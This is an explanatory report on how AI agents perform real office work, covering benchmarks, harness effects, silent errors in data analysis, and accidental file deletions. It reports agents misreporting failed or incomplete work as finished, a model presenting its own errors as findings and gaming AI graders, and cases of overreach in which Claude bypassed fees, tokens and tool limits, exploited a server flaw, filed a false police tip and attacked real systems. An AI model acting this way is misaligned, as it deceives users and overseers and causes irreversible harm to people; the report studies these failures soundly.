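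Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, had taken a freelancer 60 hours.

By mid-2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's models ran in Codex, each with an added tool for viewing the screen and clicking. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this review improved results but doesn't say by how much.

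Comparing scores within one round is a better way to judge the models. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. The increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret because Anthropic's table gives only the scores, so we can't tell whether the model or the harness improved.

### Epoch AI's own work

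Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, started this by trying to automate parts of his job. He picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and the agents failed all of them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

The larger test that followed in October 2026 had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of the six models received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help.

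Epoch graded the results with a rubric based on what it expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper adds that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easy criteria and a person would still have to find and fix the remaining faults.

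In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

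A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones. None of the six met the standard for staff on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a lower standard than the one for staff. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference would be bad at judging whether its own work is ready to submit.

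No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for models. The score of 82% is therefore more informative than the count of zero tasks.

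A different set of tasks can also reverse the ranking. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2. The tasks differ so much from Epoch's that both rankings could be right. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another reason to be careful with Astra's scores. He describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. That skill would help it less in Epoch's test, where people did the grading.

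### Professional documents

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote in Excel from a price list. In another, a government employee answers an email about a savings plan.

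Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at that time was about 4%. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the index's longer projects and to models' weakness with images and sound.

GDPval's tasks are also tidier than office work. The instructions are clear, and the model receives only the files it needs, whereas an account manager might first have to find out which of three price lists is current. A model's winning 74% of the comparisons therefore doesn't mean that it could do 74% of the job.

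The test provides little evidence about agents that work for hours. OpenAI's models had web search and Code Interpreter, much as in ordinary ChatGPT, and Claude models ran through Anthropic's chat website. Brand and Burnham think the models might do better in a harness such as Codex or Claude Code.

OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes. More recent figures exist for GDPval-AA, a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It compares models only with each other, so its scores don't show whether a model matches a professional. A September 2026 comparison by Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1853 points on the second edition of GDPval-AA and Claude Opus 5 at 1824. If the points work like ordinary Elo ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 54% of comparisons with Opus 5.

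APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, is closer to the mess of a real office. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each comes with a file system that contains the necessary files along with duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In one task, the agent has to calculate what shareholders would receive if a company became a property investment trust, using figures kept among files on unrelated companies.

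An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. The tasks take people only about two hours, but their writers refined them to be hard for models, so they may be harder than typical work in these professions.

### Business workflows and scientific work

AutomationBench tests work that spans several business applications, such as updating a customer's record and notifying the right colleagues. Its maker, Zapier, sells software that connects such applications. Each task is graded on the final state, and an agent that fails one check fails the whole task. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a check that fails an agent for sending news of a sale to the general sales address by default when it should have chosen recipients more carefully.

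In Anthropic's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 51.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%. In an analysis of older models, agents reported success in 72% to 91% of their failed runs, depending on the model. Ivanov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their study of business software.

Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on scientific tasks in a terminal. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, up from Fable 5.1's 52.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8% and Opus 5.5 58.7%. Fable 5.2 scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index, at 41.3%. The gap fits the finding that agents are better at analysis than at design, but doesn't prove it, because the two tests also differ in difficulty and grading.

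### How much of a score comes from code and the harness

These tests depend on code to different degrees. An agent can do almost no scientific work in a terminal without code, but it barely needs code to answer an email about a savings plan.

| Test | Typical products | What code contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific results | Nearly all of the work |
| Epoch's tasks | Charts, data tools, reports | Most of the work on data tools, little on research plans |
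| APEX-Agents | Short written answers | Searching files and calculating |
| GDPval | Spreadsheets, documents, emails | Formulas and formatting, but little of the wording |
| AutomationBench | Changed records, sent messages | Repeating a change across many records |
| Remote Labor Index | Designs, videos, sound, 3D models | Building many of the files |

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially when this involved moving images, sound or interactive programs. For example, a script can place every wall in a 3D model of a house, but the agent has to look at the result to see that a staircase leads nowhere.

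To measure what code itself adds, researchers have to keep the model the same and limit how it can use code. Lu and colleagues came close when they stopped their agent from changing files by command, which lowered its score on *OSWorld 2.0* by 12.4 points.

On the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects in a harness based on shell commands and 0.8% in one that operated a desktop through the screen. Those percentages correspond to four projects and two projects, too few to show that the shell-based harness was better.

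The harness had a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to its developer's models. Puzzles are not office work, but the model was the same in both runs, and the 37-point gap is larger than most of the differences between leading models in the tests above.

Brand and Burnham suspect that the APEX-Agents harness lowers the scores. It gives the model 79 tools, many of which only repackage well-known Python libraries for editing documents and slides. The model has to learn the new commands and manage the long list, when it could probably use the libraries directly. Brand and Burnham expect a harness built around code to do better, though they didn't test this.

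A better model can also save time without much change in the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI simulated these times, so users' actual waits may differ.

### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, researchers time people on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against the human times. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. The research organisation METR popularised the measure in 2025, mainly with software tasks.

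An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or spend a day on it, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works.

In OpenAI's October estimates for research tasks, the success rate fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on those of four to eight. If the rate changes at the same pace for shorter tasks, it reaches 50% on tasks of roughly a little over two hours. This estimate can't be applied to a lawyer's or an architect's work, because it is based on research tasks at an AI company, where much of the work involves code.

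The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing recorded music. They finished other jobs in minutes, including some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

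The 50% horizon isn't useful when a model's success rate is the same at every project length. Raising that rate from 45% to 55% would take the model from having no 50% horizon to having an unlimited one, making a small improvement look enormous.

Similarly, models in February 2026 did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks, although differences in graders and harnesses explain some of the gap. How long a task would take a person is therefore a weak guide to whether an agent can do it, at least outside software. The Center for AI Safety notes that the pattern may change as models improve, and for now it still reports the automation rate.

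## When the code runs but the result is wrong

In accounting, purchasing and research, a program often runs without errors and still gives a wrong answer. Some people expect coding agents to handle office tasks of almost any length or subject. Their reasoning is partly right, but it is weakest for work like this.

### The case for a general agent

The argument has three premises: people do most office work through software, code can do whatever people do through software, and coding agents write code well and repair it when it fails. If all three are true, a coding agent can do most office work.

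After two weeks with Claude Code, a journalist at Transformer argued in January 2026 that code is just a language for instructing computers, so the question to ask about a task is "can this be done digitally?" Ivanov and colleagues made a similar argument before testing it. They wrote that knowledge work happens in business apps, browsers, spreadsheets and databases, and that a coding agent can find its way around unfamiliar software by querying it and reading the error logs. They also cite research in which training on code improved models' scores on ordinary-language reasoning by up to 8.2%.

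The premise about office work leaves out what people know but never type into a computer. A purchasing manager may know that one supplier always runs late in August, or that a certain customer will accept a delay if someone phones first. The order still goes through software, but the reason for placing it elsewhere isn't recorded there. The Transformer journalist concedes something similar, comparing Claude Code to "someone smart on their first day of work" rather than an expert with decades of experience.

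An employer can write some of this knowledge down. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, worked with ten experienced practitioners to build a test of purchasing and manufacturing work. About 20 hours of interviews and 20 hours of review produced 29 kinds of task with explicit rules. But Rana and Ivanov say that their method doesn't suit work that depends on tacit managerial judgement, negotiation or persuasion, and that their instructions are clearer than many real requests. A perfect score would therefore cover only the part of the job that someone had written down.

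The premise that code can do whatever people do through software holds only if the software accepts commands from other programs. An old payroll system or a supplier's website may have only a screen interface. An agent can still click through it, but probably with worse results. Rana and Ivanov gave the same tasks to agents that accessed a company's software in three different ways. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7.

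| How the agent reached the software | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Commands sent from code | 60.7% | $5.37 |
| Controls on its web pages | 44.3% | $76.88 |
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 38.3% | $32.71 |

The agents also had different tools, so the way they reached the software may not explain the whole gap.

Repair works best when something visibly goes wrong. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested how much error messages help. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the European Union's official statistics, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. In one version, the model received the error message when a program failed and had up to two more attempts. In the other, it had the same number of attempts but received only the original question again, with no sign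 that anything had failed.

| What the model received | Programs that ran | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 78.9% | 27.8% |
| The question and a description of the data | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| The same, with up to three attempts and error messages | 100% | 76.7% |
| The same, with up to three attempts and no error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% |

Error messages helped the last few programs run, but didn't increase the number of right answers. With either kind of retry, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer, for example in the wrong unit. Retrying couldn't fix these because an answer that looks normal never triggers another attempt. The test is small, so error messages could plausibly have raised or lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

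### Twenty scenarios in a company's planning software

Ivanov and colleagues tested the whole argument in a case study published in April 2026. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) system, and filled it with products, suppliers, prices and delivery times. ERP software keeps a company's sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records in one database. The agent had a shell, access to the database and short examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty.

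In one scenario, TechStart Solutions wants 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and DesignHub Agency wants 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The seller must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies and not raise its list price. Both buyers can pay at most $300 per chair, and at that price each chair can cost the seller no more than $225.

The agent has to check the stock, divide it between the customers and have the factory make the rest. Suppose TechStart orders 40 chairs and DesignHub orders 30, but the warehouse holds only 45 and the factory needs eight days to make more. The agent should send 40 to TechStart, reserve five for DesignHub and have the factory build the other 25. If it serves DesignHub first, only 15 chairs remain for TechStart and its other 25 arrive a day late. Odoo rejects badly formed entries, but it wouldn't flag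 this allocation.

After each run, a checking program compared the database with the correct end state. It scored the agent on whether it had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked related records and followed company policy.

In a first trial of ten easy scenarios, such as entering orders for one or two customers, choosing the cheapest supplier and issuing invoices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. To challenge the agent, the researchers had to raise the difficulty to at least five decisions and five constraints, which made many tasks hard for people to work out without a computer. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in its commands to Odoo.

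The harder scenarios revealed four kinds of failure. In one task, company policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent's script looked for words such as "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst" in each supplier's name instead of checking the country in Odoo's supplier records. This filter would have accepted a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and rejected a Texan firm called Lone Star Timber.

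In another task, the agent had to write off LED boards with condensation damage. It decided that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, so it searched for a storage location called "Fridge". When the search found nothing, the agent assumed someone had already discarded the boards, but they were in the warehouse with all the others.

Agents also failed to follow rules. One scheduled days off with gaps between them, despite a policy that they must be consecutive. In harder purchasing tasks, agents looked up the required margins and delivery times correctly but didn't apply them.

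The agents almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback from Odoo, which rejects a misspelt field name but accepts an order to the wrong supplier. They suspect that training on programming tasks, where tests pass or fail, teaches models to treat code that runs as a finished job. This is plausible, but the case study didn't test it.

### The same work with newer models

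Twenty scenarios in one ERP system are a small sample, and the researchers gave examples of the four failures without counting them. In May 2026, two of the researchers followed up with ERP-Bench, the test they had built with the ten practitioners. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made more than 16,000 attempts at its 300 Odoo tasks.

An agent can go wrong even on an easy task. In one, four customers want a total of 32 sound panels within six to eight days, and the company has 27 in stock. Only two of the four suppliers can deliver in time. One has a minimum order of three panels at $380.63 each, and the other has a minimum of 11 at $278.72 each. The company sells the panels for $442.85 each and requires a margin of at least 28.7% on newly bought ones. Buying the five missing panels from the first supplier would cost $1,903, but the margin would be only 14%. The agent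 has to buy 11 from the second supplier for $3,066, six more than it needs, which gives a margin of 37%.

Agents followed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best plan in 17.4%. These averages include some weaker models and agents that clicked instead of writing code. Given five attempts at each task, agents that wrote code solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once.

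Plans that followed every rule scored 93.4 out of 100 on average for closeness to the best plan, so the agents' main weakness was breaking rules, not choosing poorly among the permitted plans. A hard task has about 120 checks on average, and breaking one of its explicit rules is enough to fail.

Companies have since released stronger models, but even the best of them in Anthropic's November comparison failed nearly half the tasks on AutomationBench.

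### Silent errors

The filter on suppliers' names and the search for the fridge both caused silent errors, in which the code ran as the agent had written it and gave a wrong result without an error message. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from ordinary business data. An agent may report total revenue when a decision depends on revenue per customer, or select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. It may also state that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

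Programmers can catch many such mistakes with tests, because they often know beforehand what a program should do with a given input. If a program adds 20% sales tax, a test can check that it turns $100 into $120. If the test fails, an agent can read the failure, change the code and quickly run the test again. Nobody can write the same kind of test for last quarter's travel spending, because the person who asks for the total doesn't know it. An audit may find the mistake months later, or it may never be found.

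Tests miss problems in software too. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had put the code in a different place from where the user needed it.

Silent errors are common in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking result without reporting a failure. In one task, the agent was supposed to put two top-five lists side by side, but it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a table with 25 rows instead of five. In another, an agent lost a year of data by combining two tables with a command that keeps only matching rows.

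A silent error has more time to spread in a long analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on sessions that averaged 33 requests about the same data. A later request might reuse an earlier result, change a definition or return to a previous version of the analysis. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session, largely because agents built on earlier mistakes or lost track of which definitions still applied. Taking more steps didn't reliably improve accuracy.

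### One dataset, different conclusions

Two analyses can also disagree without either containing a mistake. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks a US share index and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found it had grown 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the share price rose. But someone who ran only one agent would see only one of these answers.

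Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. On a question about market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used one common measure switched to the measure used in those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

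Human analysts disagree in the same way. In an earlier study, 73 research teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Two papers from 2026 tested agents on the same question and reached different conclusions about how easily a user's beliefs can influence the result.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a short statement of belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups began with nearly identical results, which diverged as the agents chose what to try next. The agents also tended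 to report results that suited their assigned beliefs. A smaller gap remained even when the data were scrambled to remove any real relationship.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But when Claude Code was told to look for supporting results, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. Belief alone may have had less effect than in Miao and colleagues' study because Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models. Miao and colleagues also made each agent choose one result from 100, which left more room for a belief to influence the choice.

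A reader can't easily spot this kind of selection. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer read summaries of 160 analyses, written in about as much detail as a published paper, and it found no major error in 86% of them. Panels of three human experts judged a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel found no major error in 78% of those.

Some analyses contain plain mistakes. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models from 2025 to run nearly 5,000 analyses. An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected about a third, for faults including invented results. The remaining analyses still reached different results, sometimes even on the direction of an effect.

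### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also mislead a user about how much of the work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of files they had to review. One task was to turn a software team's list of outstanding work into a plan, and another was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fitted within the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything.

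The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user in its final report, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. The measure was lenient because it counted a file as read if the agent read a single line found only in that file. Letting sub-agents share the reading increased the number of complete reviews, but the reports on incomplete ones were no less misleading.

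The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether incomplete reviews would miss more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, against 32% for agents that had opened every file. Three of the five tasks were code reviews, and the researchers designed all five to require thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in simpler work. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both from 2026.

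### Checks on results

A *control total* is a figure from another source that a result should match, such as the closing balance on a bank statement or the number of invoices in a folder. A folder of 412 invoices, for example, should produce 412 rows. This check would catch the lost year of data and the table with 25 rows. It would miss a $500 hotel bill that the agent filed under "training", or two errors that cancel out, because the total stays the same.

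Software can run similar checks automatically. Yan and colleagues built a system that won't combine two lists until the agent specifies which rows belong together. It also rejects a search for "United States" if the full list of countries in the data contains only "USA" and "Canada". Such a check might have caught the mistake in the fridge search, where the agent treated an empty result as a fact about the boards.

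The system reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 across 1,054 tasks. Mistakes in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the results delivered, but mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A search for the wrong group of customers is harder for a program to detect than a search that matches nothing.

Another check is to give the agent a case with a known answer. A company could have it prepare last year's accounts before trusting it with this year's. This can reveal a wrong choice of data as well as a wrong calculation, but not a problem that is new this year, such as the company's first invoice in a foreign currency.

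An agent may also adapt its method to the known case. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build new agents from written requirements and a few example cases. The new agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged only 9.9 on cases the coding agents had not seen. The company should therefore use several different cases and keep their answers where the agent can't reach them.

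The check itself can also be wrong. In the first version of Necula's test, the instructions didn't specify the format for units and rankings, so the scoring program rejected answers with the right figures. That lowered the score by 23.4 points when the model had error messages. Rana and Ivanov cite the opposite fault in a test of airline customer service, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. When they tested their own checker, doing nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks and the correct solution got full marks on all of them.

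In *independent recomputation*, a second person or agent repeats the work from the original data without seeing the first result. This catches slips that two workers are unlikely to both make, such as a mistyped amount. It is less useful when both misunderstand the task in the same way. In programming tasks, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that a model that misread a task tended to produce almost the same wrong fix in all five attempts. Using a different model helps only partly. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where at least one of them did.

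If the two results differ, someone still has to find out whether one is wrong or both are reasonable. Gao and Xiao built a team of agents for this and tried it on ten published studies. One agent lists the choices an analyst could make, another removes the invalid ones, a third runs a set of valid combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used an alternative.

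The code reviewer caught several errors, including two that Gao and Xiao write "would have produced plausible numbers". The median cost was $56 per study, low enough for routine use. But the method can't test a choice that no agent tries. In the trading experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

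## Accidental damage and actions beyond the request

A user who notices a wrong total can ask the agent to redo the work. But an agent can also damage the files it is working on or act on systems that nobody asked it to touch. If it overwrites the consultant's receipts, there may be nothing left to redo the work from.

Changes to files and accounts are side effects, and most of them are what the user wants, as when an agent tidies a folder. The harm from an unwanted side effect depends largely on scope and reversibility. The *scope* of a request is the set of files, accounts and actions it covers, including those the user takes for granted. The consultant who asks for an expense report has agreed to a new workbook and probably to some temporary files, but not to having her receipts renamed. *Reversibility* is how completely and easily someone can undo a change.

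| Change | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Moving or renaming files | A record of the old places and names |
| Overwriting a file | An earlier version saved elsewhere |
| Deleting files from a shell | A backup |
| Sending an email or submitting a form | Nothing undoes it, though a correction may help |

An agent can do permanent damage without going beyond the request. If a user asks it to delete duplicate receipts, it may mistake a unique receipt for a duplicate and delete it for good. Sorting the receipts into monthly folders without being asked does go beyond the request, but the agent can move them back in seconds.

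### Why a shell command can do so much damage

Someone who deletes files by hand selects them on the screen and can see what they are, while a shell command applies to everything in the folder or matching the pattern it names. On a Mac or a Linux computer, "rm -rf photos" deletes the folder "photos" and everything in it, whether that is one photograph or 50,000. The "r" includes every folder inside, and the "f" stops the command from asking for confirmation.

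The recycle bin usually can't restore a file that an agent deletes from a shell. The desktop moves deleted files to the bin, but a shell's delete command normally skips it and frees the disk space for other data. Recovery software can sometimes retrieve the file, but only if nothing has overwritten it.

An agent can also destroy a file without running a delete command. If it renames photographs by date and two are from the same day, the second may replace the first unless the script checks for duplicate names. Exporting a document as a PDF can overwrite a PDF with the same name in the destination folder.

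Many accidents start with a wrong *path*, the address of a file or folder. A shell treats a space as the end of a name, so "rm -rf receipts old", meant to delete one folder called "receipts old", deletes two folders called "receipts" and "old". Scripts also store paths under short labels called variables. If two parts of a script use the same label for different folders, the script can delete the wrong one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files, to a collision between variables.

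### A syllabus and a year of lecture notes

In early November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), an article in a Polish computer magazine, reproduces his post on X about what happened next: "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus." ("Con law" is constitutional law.)

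Baude attached a screenshot of Claude's message to him. The fullest account of the message is a Chinese-language Sina article, *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Claude told Baude, who had not yet noticed, that it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes, so the original job wasn't done either. It asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

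In the Polish translation, the files cannot be restored, while in the Chinese one they have not been restored yet. The Chinese version fits better with the question about Dropbox. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox and shared the story as a public service announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

The cause is still unknown. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November and notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it reached his files. Cross suggests that Claude may have misread the instruction, its file tools may have had a bug, or its permissions may have been broader than Baude intended. In reply to a question online, Baude said he had told Claude only to update page numbers in old class notes. The published accounts don't include his exact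 wording or the command that deleted the files.

Claude also wrote that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". This doesn't help to find the cause, because Claude wrote the explanation afterwards and "carelessness" would fit a mistyped path, a faulty script or a misunderstood request equally well.

### Deletions during clean-up

Even a job about page numbers can involve deleting files, because agents often make copies, convert files or build test folders as they work, then delete what they no longer need. Claude might have converted Baude's old Word files to read them, then deleted too much when it cleaned up. That is a guess, but other users have reported similar deletions.

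Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that Claude's script deleted 15 years of family pictures by running "rm -rf" on the existing photo folder instead of what was supposed to be a separate, empty one. Davidov couldn't find the pictures in the computer's trash or in iCloud, Apple's online storage, but he recovered them after Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores an earlier backup. Cowork runs its commands in a sandbox, but that doesn't protect a folder that the user has opened to the agent.

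In another case, Claude mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

The largest reported loss comes from a developer's Reddit post in September 2026. The post is no longer online and nobody has independently verified it, but the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarises it. The developer had told Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the originals.

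When Claude Code cleared the test area, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 were working files. Cross says the deletion took 103 seconds, so the developer had little chance to intervene. It also destroyed the earlier versions kept by git, which could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

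### Mistakes and overreach

In each of these clean-up cases, Claude apparently intended something harmless, such as removing an empty folder or an old test copy, but the command did something else. In *overreach*, the command does what the agent intended, but the request didn't cover that action. This often happens when an agent meets an obstacle, such as a login page or a fee, and works around it instead of stopping.

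Suppose an airline charges the consultant $15 for a copy of an old invoice. Her agent should report that the invoice is missing and that a copy costs $15. If it instead downloads the invoice from an unprotected address on the airline's website, the expense report will be complete and correct, but she never authorised the method and may be held responsible for it. More careful handling of paths would not prevent this.

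Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes real cases. They fall into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token, a code that works like a password.
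- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

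Claude used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. Restoring the agent's computer from a backup would not have withdrawn the tip.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is a strong safeguard for tests, which can often use imitation websites, but it is of little use to someone who wants an agent to book a train or look up a supplier's prices.

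Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the earlier cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet.

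The false information explains only part of what happened. When researchers changed one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins but less reassuring about the October cases, because forms, fees and logins are common in office work and an agent can run into them without any instruction to attack.

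### How often it happens

Stories about lost files don't show how often agents lose them. People post about a deleted syllabus, but rarely about a folder an agent sorted without trouble. A user may also blame an agent for something another program did. Tests and monitoring provide rates, but the rates depend heavily on what researchers counted and under what conditions.

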